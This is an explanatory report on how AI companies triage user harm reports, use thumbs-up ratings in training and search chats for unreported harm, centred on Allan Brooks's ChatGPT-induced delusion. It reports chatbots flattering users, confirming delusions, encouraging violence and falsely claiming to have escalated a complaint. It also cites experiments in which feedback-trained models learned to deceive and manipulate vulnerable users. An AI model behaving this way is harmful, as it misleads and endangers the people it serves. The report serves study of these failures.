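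The escalation Brooks asked for might not have helped much either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. His report belonged with the safety team, but a user can hardly be expected to know that.

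Brooks wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts from the conversation. Adler found that OpenAI still did not engage with the details. The report had now failed at the investigation step, even though Brooks had supplied the evidence that staff usually lack.

A support agent eventually sent a more serious answer, which said that OpenAI understood the gravity of the situation and that the situation showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Milton notes that the email appeared to come from a human, though it was signed without a surname. In the passages that Milton and the lawyers quote, the agent describes the problem well but does not say who would investigate it or what would happen next. After reading the email, Brooks decided to sue. His case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings,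 LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

In the lawsuit, Brooks's lawyers use both the support agent's candid sentence and the automated replies against OpenAI, so having agents admit less may not protect a company. It would be safer for the agent to acknowledge what the user has described, avoid guessing at the cause and commit the company to a next step that it will actually take.

Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, acknowledging that it receives an enormous volume of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped to handle users in crisis. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that he recommends staffing support with experts trained to handle such traumatic experiences. These experts would not have to answer every email about a forgotten password, but the company would need a reliable way to send them the emails from users in crisis.

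### OpenAI's escalation rules and later changes

According to *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), when OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team trained on the company's usage policies. The team can ban the account, and if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

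These rules cover conversations that OpenAI detects, not complaints that users send. They would not have helped Brooks, who threatened nobody. The post also gives no staffing numbers, training requirements or response times for the support desk.

Most of the changes OpenAI has announced since concern the chatbot's replies. It directs more users to professional help and encourages breaks during long sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Milton reports that it later worked with more than 170 mental health experts, who helped it cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, so such figures deserve some caution. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is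 Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI has also hired a forensic psychiatrist to study the problem.

Better replies should reduce the number of people who need to complain, but they don't help someone whose complaint gets a form response. None of these announcements describes new training for support agents or a new route from the support desk to the safety team. An undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, *How do I report a critical safety & liability issue*, shows how frustrating the support desk can be, though one thread can't show how common the problem is. One user emailed support and got a form response pointing to the help page, where a chatbot told the user to contact support.

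Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read OpenAI users' chats, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes another group, which looks for disturbing content, as tiny and unable to keep up. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it also uses AI judges to look for faults across millions of conversations. The company therefore already has methods for reviewing long chats and could apply them to the conversations that users complain about.

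### Four questions for triage

A support desk could sort harm reports with four questions, asked in a fixed order.

1. **Is anyone in danger now?** The first person to read the report answers this from the message alone, without waiting for the chat log. Mentions of suicide or violence are obvious signs, but so are several nights without sleep, a refusal to eat or a plan to act on a false belief. OpenAI itself gives the example of a sleepless user who feels invincible and thinks they can drive around the clock. If the answer is yes or unclear, a trained person replies at once, asks directly whether the user is safe and gives the number of a local crisis line.
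2. **Has harm occurred?** Staff record what the reporter describes, such as lost sleep, money, work or relationships, with dates where possible. They don't need proof at this stage. A "no" does not close the report, because a user who noticed the problem in time may have found the same flaw that hurts someone else.
3. **Did the model's behaviour contribute?** This usually requires the log. The reviewer looks for the points where the conversation could have gone differently, such as when the user asked whether the story was real or mentioned a worried relative. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and a report marked "cannot tell" still goes to the safety team.
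4. **Are other users exposed?** The safety team checks whether the model is still in use with the same settings, whether similar reports have come in, and whether the behaviour reappears when staff replay the conversation history.

The company should first check whether the user is in danger, because this is the only question where a delay of hours may be fatal. It should assess the danger separately from what the model did. A suicidal user may need urgent help even if the chatbot behaved well, and a user who has fully recovered may have found a flaw that affects millions of people. The company should therefore look after the person and investigate the model at the same time, with one named employee responsible for both.

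A company that takes these reports also has to decide in advance when to call the emergency services. If it follows OpenAI's 2025 rule of not reporting self-harm to the police, its reply is its main way to help the user. A relative who writes in can often do more, by staying with the person or calling for help, so the reply to a relative should explain what to do in an emergency.

The later questions depend on facts that reporters often leave out. The company can look up several of them itself.

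| Fact | Why an investigator needs it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The company may have changed the model since | Account records |
| Memory settings | Earlier conversations can affect a reply | Account records |
| Length of use | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and long days may indicate a crisis | Account records and the reporter |
| Transcript | It contains what the chatbot actually wrote | The company's own copy, or the user's export |
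| Consent to read it | The conversation is private | The user |

Users may not think to mention memory, which Brooks's lawyers allege OpenAI turned on by default. Length of use also matters because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledges.

The request for consent should state which conversations staff want to read, who will read them and whether the company will also use them for testing or training. Users should be able to refuse and still get help. A relative can describe what happened but can't consent on the user's behalf unless the law allows it. Staff should also ask the user early on not to delete anything, because a user who feels betrayed may well erase the chat log. Milton describes Joe Alary, another Ontario man with a delusional spiral, who erased all of his AI companion's files when he realised what had happened.

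The acknowledgement also needs a case number. When OpenAI answered one of the 20 test reports CCDH filed in September 2025, it did not indicate which one.

### Reports that contain delusional claims

Brooks wrote to OpenAI after he recovered his judgment. If he had written ten days earlier, his report would have looked very different. On May 15 he was telling cryptography experts on LinkedIn that his system had broken the newest encryption standards, and he sent similar packages to government agencies. A support agent who received one of these messages might have deleted it as spam or forwarded it to the security team as a poor vulnerability report.

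Staff can learn to recognise the common patterns. A study of 17 reported cases, summarised by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), found three recurring themes. Some users believed they were having a spiritual awakening, were on a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth. Others thought the chatbot was sentient or godlike, and a third group had fallen in love with it or become strongly attached to it. If an email contains any of these themes, the agent should ask about the conversation behind it, whatever the email appears to be about.

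The agent should separate what the person claims about the world from what they claim about the chatbot. Brooks had not broken modern encryption, but ChatGPT had told him that he had, and anyone with the log could confirm that it did. A false belief about physics or the secret service doesn't make the rest of the report unreliable. The claim about the world may also be partly true. If a user describes a specific security hole, the security team can check it while a trained agent keeps writing to the user.

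Replying is harder, because "Thank you for this important discovery" could strengthen the user's delusion, while a blunt correction could end the conversation. University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* advises families to ask questions, listen and introduce counterarguments gently, because people with a developing psychosis may already feel that the world is against them. It recommends firmer steps, such as calling emergency services, when there is a risk of harm. Support agents aren't therapists, but they can follow the same approach. For example, an agent could write that OpenAI cannot confirm the theory, then ask what ChatGPT said about it and how the user has been sleeping.

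The article also suggests having the person compare answers from different chatbots. When Brooks first took his theory to Gemini, though, it replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory worked, and ChatGPT used that reply to encourage him further. He got a sober answer only when he asked again in neutral, hypothetical terms, so an agent who suggests a second chatbot should probably also suggest how to word the question. Psychiatrists' clearest advice for a crisis is to stop using the chatbot. Time reports that stopping can be as painful as a breakup or a bereavement, so the agent should mention that the user may find it hard.

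Ignoring the message can also do harm. According to Brooks's lawyers, he grew more worried and paranoid when the agencies did not answer, and ChatGPT told him their silence showed how serious his discoveries were. Even a short human reply might have made that explanation less convincing.

Agents also need to be careful with standard phrases. On May 17, ChatGPT told Brooks that a national security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking for a black van before leaving the house. Someone in that state could read "our team is monitoring your account" as confirmation. It would be better to say exactly what will happen, for example that one employee would like to read three conversations and will do so only if the user agrees.

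### Brooks's email under this procedure

**Danger.** A careful reader would mark the danger to Brooks as unclear, and a trained agent would write to him the same day. He said the worst was over, and the passages Adler quotes don't mention suicide. But he had just come out of weeks of poor sleep and missed meals, and he described a severe psychological impact.

**Harm.** Brooks explicitly reported psychological harm. The agent would record it and ask about his work, money and family. He had used up a week of holiday, withdrawn from his sons and damaged his professional reputation with the messages he sent.

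The email contained several claims about the model's behaviour that staff could check, including the tractor beam and the advice to contact the National Security Agency. Brooks had already offered the transcripts, so the company needed only to accept them and agree on who would read them. Searching the log for "crazy" would have led a reviewer to the exchange in which Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". On May 19 Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT assured him that he was not. When Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers over one of the conversations, they flagged most of ChatGPT's messages.

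The risk to other users should have worried OpenAI most. In late April, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and Brooks's spiral began about a week after it said so. His email was therefore early evidence that GPT-4o, which a very large number of people were using, was still too sycophantic. OpenAI should have sent the email to its safety team even if Brooks had never wanted a reply.

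A first reply to him might have read as follows.

> Dear Allan, I work on OpenAI's support team, and I have read your whole message. I'm sorry this happened to you. Are you safe right now, and are you able to eat and sleep? If not, please call the crisis line below or someone you trust. ChatGPT cannot send reports to us, so if it told you that it had, that was not true. Your email has reached us, and your case number is below. I would like to pass your email to the people who work on the model. May they also read the conversations you mention? I will still help you if you say no. Please stop using ChatGPT for now, even if that feels hard. I will write again by Friday.

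The agent could write this reply without deciding whether ChatGPT caused the breakdown. It also corrects the false report, which Brooks might otherwise have kept waiting for. Its last sentence is a commitment, so the company should give a date only if someone will check that the agent meets it.

### How many staff a channel needs

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", as quoted by Rainforest Journalism Fund. OpenAI has since cautioned that the estimates are uncertain and may change significantly. The signs also don't mean that the model harmed these users, many of whom may already have been ill.

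If 1 percent of these people sent a report each week, the company would receive 5,600 reports a week. At 10 minutes per report, handling them would take about 933 hours, or roughly 23 full-time staff working 40 hours a week each. The 1 percent and the 10 minutes are both assumptions, since there is no public data to base them on.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions.

| Share who report | Reports a week | Staff at 10 minutes each | Staff at 30 minutes each | Staff at 60 minutes each |
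|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 560 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1% | 5,600 | 23 | 70 | 140 |
| 5% | 28,000 | 117 | 350 | 700 |

Ten minutes is probably enough to check for danger, record the harm and send a short personal reply, but it isn't enough for an investigation. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to read Brooks's million words, so staff would have to search for the important passages or use software to find them. If one report in ten needed an extra hour of this work, the middle estimate would rise from 23 staff to 37. If leave, training and breaks also cut each person's productive time from 40 hours a week to 30, the company would need 50 people.

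A small company can't simply scale these numbers down, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, even if hardly any reports arrive. It may do better to hire an outside crisis service for nights and weekends, as long as the service can reach someone at the company in an emergency.

For a large company, the bigger difficulty is finding the harm reports among all its other mail. Suppose support receives a million messages a week, 5,600 of them harm reports. If people spent 30 seconds on each message to pick these out, the company would need 208 staff for that alone. Some automated sorting is therefore hard to avoid.

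Suppose instead that a classifier finds 90 percent of the harm reports and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other messages. It would pass on 5,040 real reports and about 9,900 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of what the team opened would be irrelevant. But if staff could handle a real report in 10 minutes and dismiss a false alarm in one, 25 people could handle the whole load. Because the false alarms would add relatively little work, the company could accept more of them in order to miss fewer people.

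The classifier would still miss 560 reports a week, and their senders would get standard answers like the ones Brooks received. The company could catch some of these reports by requiring a human to read any reply in which a user objects to an automated answer or mentions harm. Under that rule, Brooks would have reached a person with his second email.

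## User ratings as a signal of harm

OpenAI's support desk advised Allan Brooks to give ChatGPT's incorrect replies a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down might have affected the model more than his email did. Companies use ratings to train chatbots and to choose which version to release, so a rating can change a model's behaviour without any employee reading it. But users also give high ratings to some conversations that harm them, and training on those ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic.

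### How ratings enter training

When a user gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rating a reply on Claude's website likewise shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic. For business customers, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* It doesn't combine the rated conversation with the user's other chats. Separating the conversation from the user's ID and other chats protects privacy but makes it harder to follow up with the user, as with feedback on Gemini.

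OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the late stage of training in which user ratings affect the model. The company takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

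Users can't rate every reply a model produces during training, so a company can train a second model to predict which ones they would like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Meta.

1. **Choose a signal.** The researchers chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a Meta AI reply. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and the link was stronger than for a thumbs-up.
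2. **Collect examples.** They gathered a million replies, with and without hearts. Only about 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so they raised the share to 10 percent in the training data.
3. **Train a predictor.** This model reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will receive a heart.
4. **Reward the chatbot.** The chatbot writes four replies to a prompt, and training favours the one with the best score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the researchers set the weight of hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
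5. **Test the result on users.** The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version trained without them. The version with 0.3 received 28 percent more.

As the chatbot earned more hearts, its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". A model trained heavily to earn hearts could also learn to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". The predictor penalised some justified refusals because users rarely reward them. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem. But they built that reward from prompts and replies with harmful intent, so it might not penalise a friendly reply that endorses a delusion.

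Hearts also clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including those in which people bond with the chatbot, so attached users probably influenced the predictor out of proportion to their number.

The weight given to predicted user approval matters because a flattering reply can score lower on every other measure and still have the higher total. Suppose a company multiplies predicted approval by a weight and adds it to the main reward. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.78. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.05 to 0.95. The flattering reply has the higher total whenever the weight is above one third.

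Companies can also use ratings to decide whether to release a finished model. Han and colleagues found that their predictor's scores closely tracked the hearts that ten versions of the chatbot later received (a correlation of 0.95). They suggest using the predictor, alongside checks on safety and accuracy, to block releases that users would like less. Without those checks, a company might reject an update that made the chatbot better at contradicting delusions, because users with delusions would probably give it fewer hearts.

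### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, later reported that engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

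HH did worse in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in hands-on testing. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew about the sycophancy before it launched HH.

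When deciding whether to release HH, OpenAI had to choose between its staff's judgment and its test results. HH did well in A/B tests and most other tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and replies on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

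OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot had also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

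In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the reversal, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer analysis on May 2, it added that the update had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

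According to the Times, the teams that examined HH concluded more simply that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In both accounts, ratings were at least partly responsible. OpenAI's posts don't give the weights or the results of retraining without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from ratings. The company also presented its explanation as an early assessment.

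The reversal did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, the late-March version, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. He had already received strange emails from enthralled users in March, before HH came out.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. In the first post, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. These commitments addressed the main errors of April, but the company still had a commercial reason to care what users liked. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head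 of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### How users rate conversations that mislead them

OpenAI's A/B test results fit those of controlled experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), some participants read hypothetical exchanges and others talked to a chatbot live. Both groups rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also considered the sycophantic chatbot more reliable and more moral, and users who trust a chatbot in this way have little reason to press thumbs-down.

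*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examined the same question in real conversations. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. They can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

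The main sample contained 1.5 million conversations on Claude's website from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a fairly lenient standard because "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. The table shows the top two levels of the scale and how often severe cases occurred in the main sample. The last two columns come from a separate set of rated conversations.

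| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Frequency of severe cases | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings after signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Chatbot validates questionable beliefs | Chatbot confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment distortion | User regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong | User hands over moral judgment systematically | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
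| Action distortion | User regularly delegates significant decisions | User delegates many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe reality distortion potential. Brooks's conversation would presumably have counted as severe, because ChatGPT confirmed his delusion and invented support for it.

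Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used rated conversations to study users' opinions and changes over time. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 percent of the 563,612 interactions in this second dataset, which covered October 2024 to November 2025. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion.

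When transcripts contained signs that users had been affected, ratings varied with the kind of effect. Ratings were well below average where the transcript showed distorted actions or value judgments. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, gave above-average ratings. They made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and most continued to express those beliefs, although some had lost money or damaged relationships.

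This contrast partly reflects how the researchers detected each kind of harm. They identified distorted actions and judgments largely from expressions of regret, and someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice will naturally rate it badly. They identified false beliefs from signs that the user had accepted them. The study therefore can't show that people recognise bad advice sooner than false beliefs, but it does show that a person who still believes the chatbot may rate it highly. Micky Small, for example, might have rated Solara highly until she got home from the beach.

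A company that looks for harm only among thumbs-down ratings will therefore miss most of these users. On average, 79.8 percent of rated conversations had a thumbs-up, so about one in five had a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down share was even lower where users had adopted false beliefs, so a reviewer who read every thumbs-down conversation would miss at least four in five of the rated conversations in that group, as well as all the unrated ones. Recovery can take months, so few people are likely to go back and change an old rating.

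The overall trend in ratings could also mislead a company. The share of Claude ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations. The researchers could not identify the cause of this increase. More vulnerable people may have started to give feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Users may also have complained less about simple errors as models improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

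The ratings have other limitations. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may do so mostly when it was unusually good or bad. The researchers treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation and could not know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because conversations with disempowerment potential were more common in 2025, when users were rating Claude more highly overall.

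### Training on ratings from vulnerable users

If misled users give high ratings, a model trained on those ratings might learn to mislead them more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one scenario, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the first group, even when that group made up only 2 percent of users, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

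An A/B test would probably not reveal such a problem, because 98 percent of users would see a well-behaved chatbot and the other 2 percent would be satisfied. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change either. The researchers tried adding safety training and using a second model to filter out problematic conversations. Both had limited success, and the filter sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

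In another scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. ChatGPT's false assurance to Brooks that it had escalated his report looks similar, although its cause is unknown.

These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots. Another language model supplied the ratings, and the vulnerable users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom give such hints when describing themselves, though a chatbot with memory may have a lot of information about them. Williams and colleagues also trained mainly on user feedback, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine it with other rewards.

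### The case for using ratings

Ratings are plentiful because a user can give one in a second without explaining what happened. OpenAI considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They are especially good for detecting faults that users notice at once, such as a reply that ignores the question. A company can also spot a sudden fault from a falling score before anyone has written a complaint.

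Public reaction exposed HH's sycophancy within two days, which suggests that users can recognise flattery, although A/B testers had liked the same model. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who could compare HH with the version they had used earlier that week and share ridiculous examples online. Users did not protest in the same way when OpenAI restored GG, perhaps because GG was an improvement on HH. Public complaints may therefore reveal abrupt changes more reliably than tendencies that users have grown used to.

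A high rating for a potentially disempowering conversation may also reflect a real preference. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that its results could show "a robust human desire to defer". In one of its invented examples, a tired user with a work deadline who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The study classes the first reply as supporting disempowerment, yet many people would reasonably prefer it. Preference is a much weaker defence of replies that support false beliefs, because a user who accepts a delusion has not chosen to be misled.

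The example comes from a test of a preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer and is used to score replies during training. Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, scored the commanding reply higher. But across 360 such prompts, using this model to select replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. A company can therefore avoid some of the bias in raw ratings by basing its reward on more carefully chosen preferences, but that alone may not reduce the harm.

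Rated conversations are also useful for testing new models, whether the rating is positive or negative. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons and in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. Researchers gave a new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

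The researchers had already found sycophancy in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer, so the researchers wrote artificial training scenarios based on the ways people push back. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on these scenarios, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. Anthropic changed other things between the two models, so it could not attribute the improvement to the new scenarios alone. Fortune (2025) had quoted an expert view that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

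A company could make ratings more informative by asking again later. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a long conversation about a discovery or a relationship, the company could ask a month later whether the advice had helped and whether the user still believed what the chatbot had written. Someone who had recovered from a delusion by then could report the harm without having to find a form. The company would need the user's permission to keep the rating linked to the account. It should also read some of the highly rated conversations, since people who are still deluded would probably give another positive answer.

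## Searching conversations for unreported harm

AI companies store users' conversations and can also search them for harm that nobody has reported. A search could find people who are still deluded and would never complain or press thumbs-down. OpenAI had not begun such searches when Allan Brooks complained in 2025 and, according to Khaleej Times, did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. Companies now have several ways to search for unreported harm.

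| Method | Input | Output | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One message, sometimes with a few before it | A label, such as "self-harm" | Software that blocks replies, flags chats or counts cases |
| AI judge | A whole conversation | An account of what went wrong and how badly | Researchers |
| Grouped summaries | Many conversations | Common themes, ideally without names | Researchers |
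| Safety summary | A user's earlier conversations | A short note about past signs of danger | The chatbot |
| Human review | A flagged conversation and related activity | A decision to dismiss, escalate, ban or refer | Staff who enforce the rules |

### Classifiers

A classifier scores a message for a trait and applies a label if the score passes a threshold. The company sets the threshold. A lower one catches more real cases but also flags more harmless messages. OpenAI runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and automatically blocks those that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. This can stop dangerous instructions, but it probably lets through a reply that praises a user's imaginary discovery.

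Other classifiers detect flattery. OpenAI developed a set of them in research with MIT and made them public in 2025. Adler ran them on Brooks's transcript, and more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Futurism. OpenAI had not said whether it was using these classifiers on live conversations.

Adler's results show that OpenAI already had tools that could detect what went wrong in Brooks's case. Before using them to raise alerts, the company would need to know how often they flag ordinary conversations. ChatGPT presumably agrees with most people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, so a tool that checks only for agreement could flag conversations constantly. Repeated praise for the user's uniqueness over three weeks would be a stronger sign of harm.

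### The labels in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*

Moore and colleagues' March 2026 study of 19 harmed users' chat logs shows in detail how to build such a search. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read the logs, drafted 53 labels and cut them to 28, revising the definitions whenever human readers and a language model disagreed. The labels cover sycophancy, emotional bonds, delusional content, talk of harm, and signs of the user's mental health. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted. For most labels, a score of 7 or higher counted as a match, but to reduce false alarms, the researchers required at least a 9 for labels concerning harm.

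To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The model matched the majority of human readers 77.9 percent of the time. It agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.61), but agreement varied greatly between labels. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. ChatGPT's false claim that it had escalated Brooks's complaint belongs under that label, so a company could not yet rely on this tool to find other users who had received the same false assurance.

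Two of the researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, even with the stricter threshold. The team had particular trouble getting the model to distinguish role play from sincere statements. A classifier may also miss euphemisms for suicide. Because this check covered only flagged messages, it can't measure how many real cases the model missed.

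The labels still show some patterns that a company could search for. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long after a message with romantic interest. This is a correlation, and attached users may simply talk for longer.

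When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in a third, though one passage of the paper puts the rate of encouragement at 17 percent. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

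Moore and colleagues warn against using their labels to diagnose a delusional conversation. They had no comparison group of healthy users, and many of the behaviours they label also occur in harmless chats. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages that a person will then read.

A company would also have to decide how much text to examine at once. The logs contained 4,761 conversations, with an average of about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages per user. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A search that examined each conversation separately would often cover only part of a spiral, and a user who opened a new chat every morning might never trigger an alarm based on conversation length.

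### OpenAI's prevalence estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates of serious mental health problems among ChatGPT users, including the one for psychosis and mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives the weekly shares. The last column converts them to numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
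|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Georgetown Law (2025) pointed out that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified the problematic exchanges behind these numbers, what standards its definitions followed, or why it left out conditions such as substance abuse disorder. OpenAI also did not commit to regular updates and warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". No newer figures for these three groups appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

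The missing error rates matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. A share of 0.07 percent is about one user in 1,430, and if OpenAI's method wrongly flagged that share of healthy users, it would produce the same estimate even if nobody were psychotic or manic. Missed cases, such as users who never mention their delusions, would make the estimate too low. A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, because the same 560,000 people could show signs every week, or most of them could be new each week.

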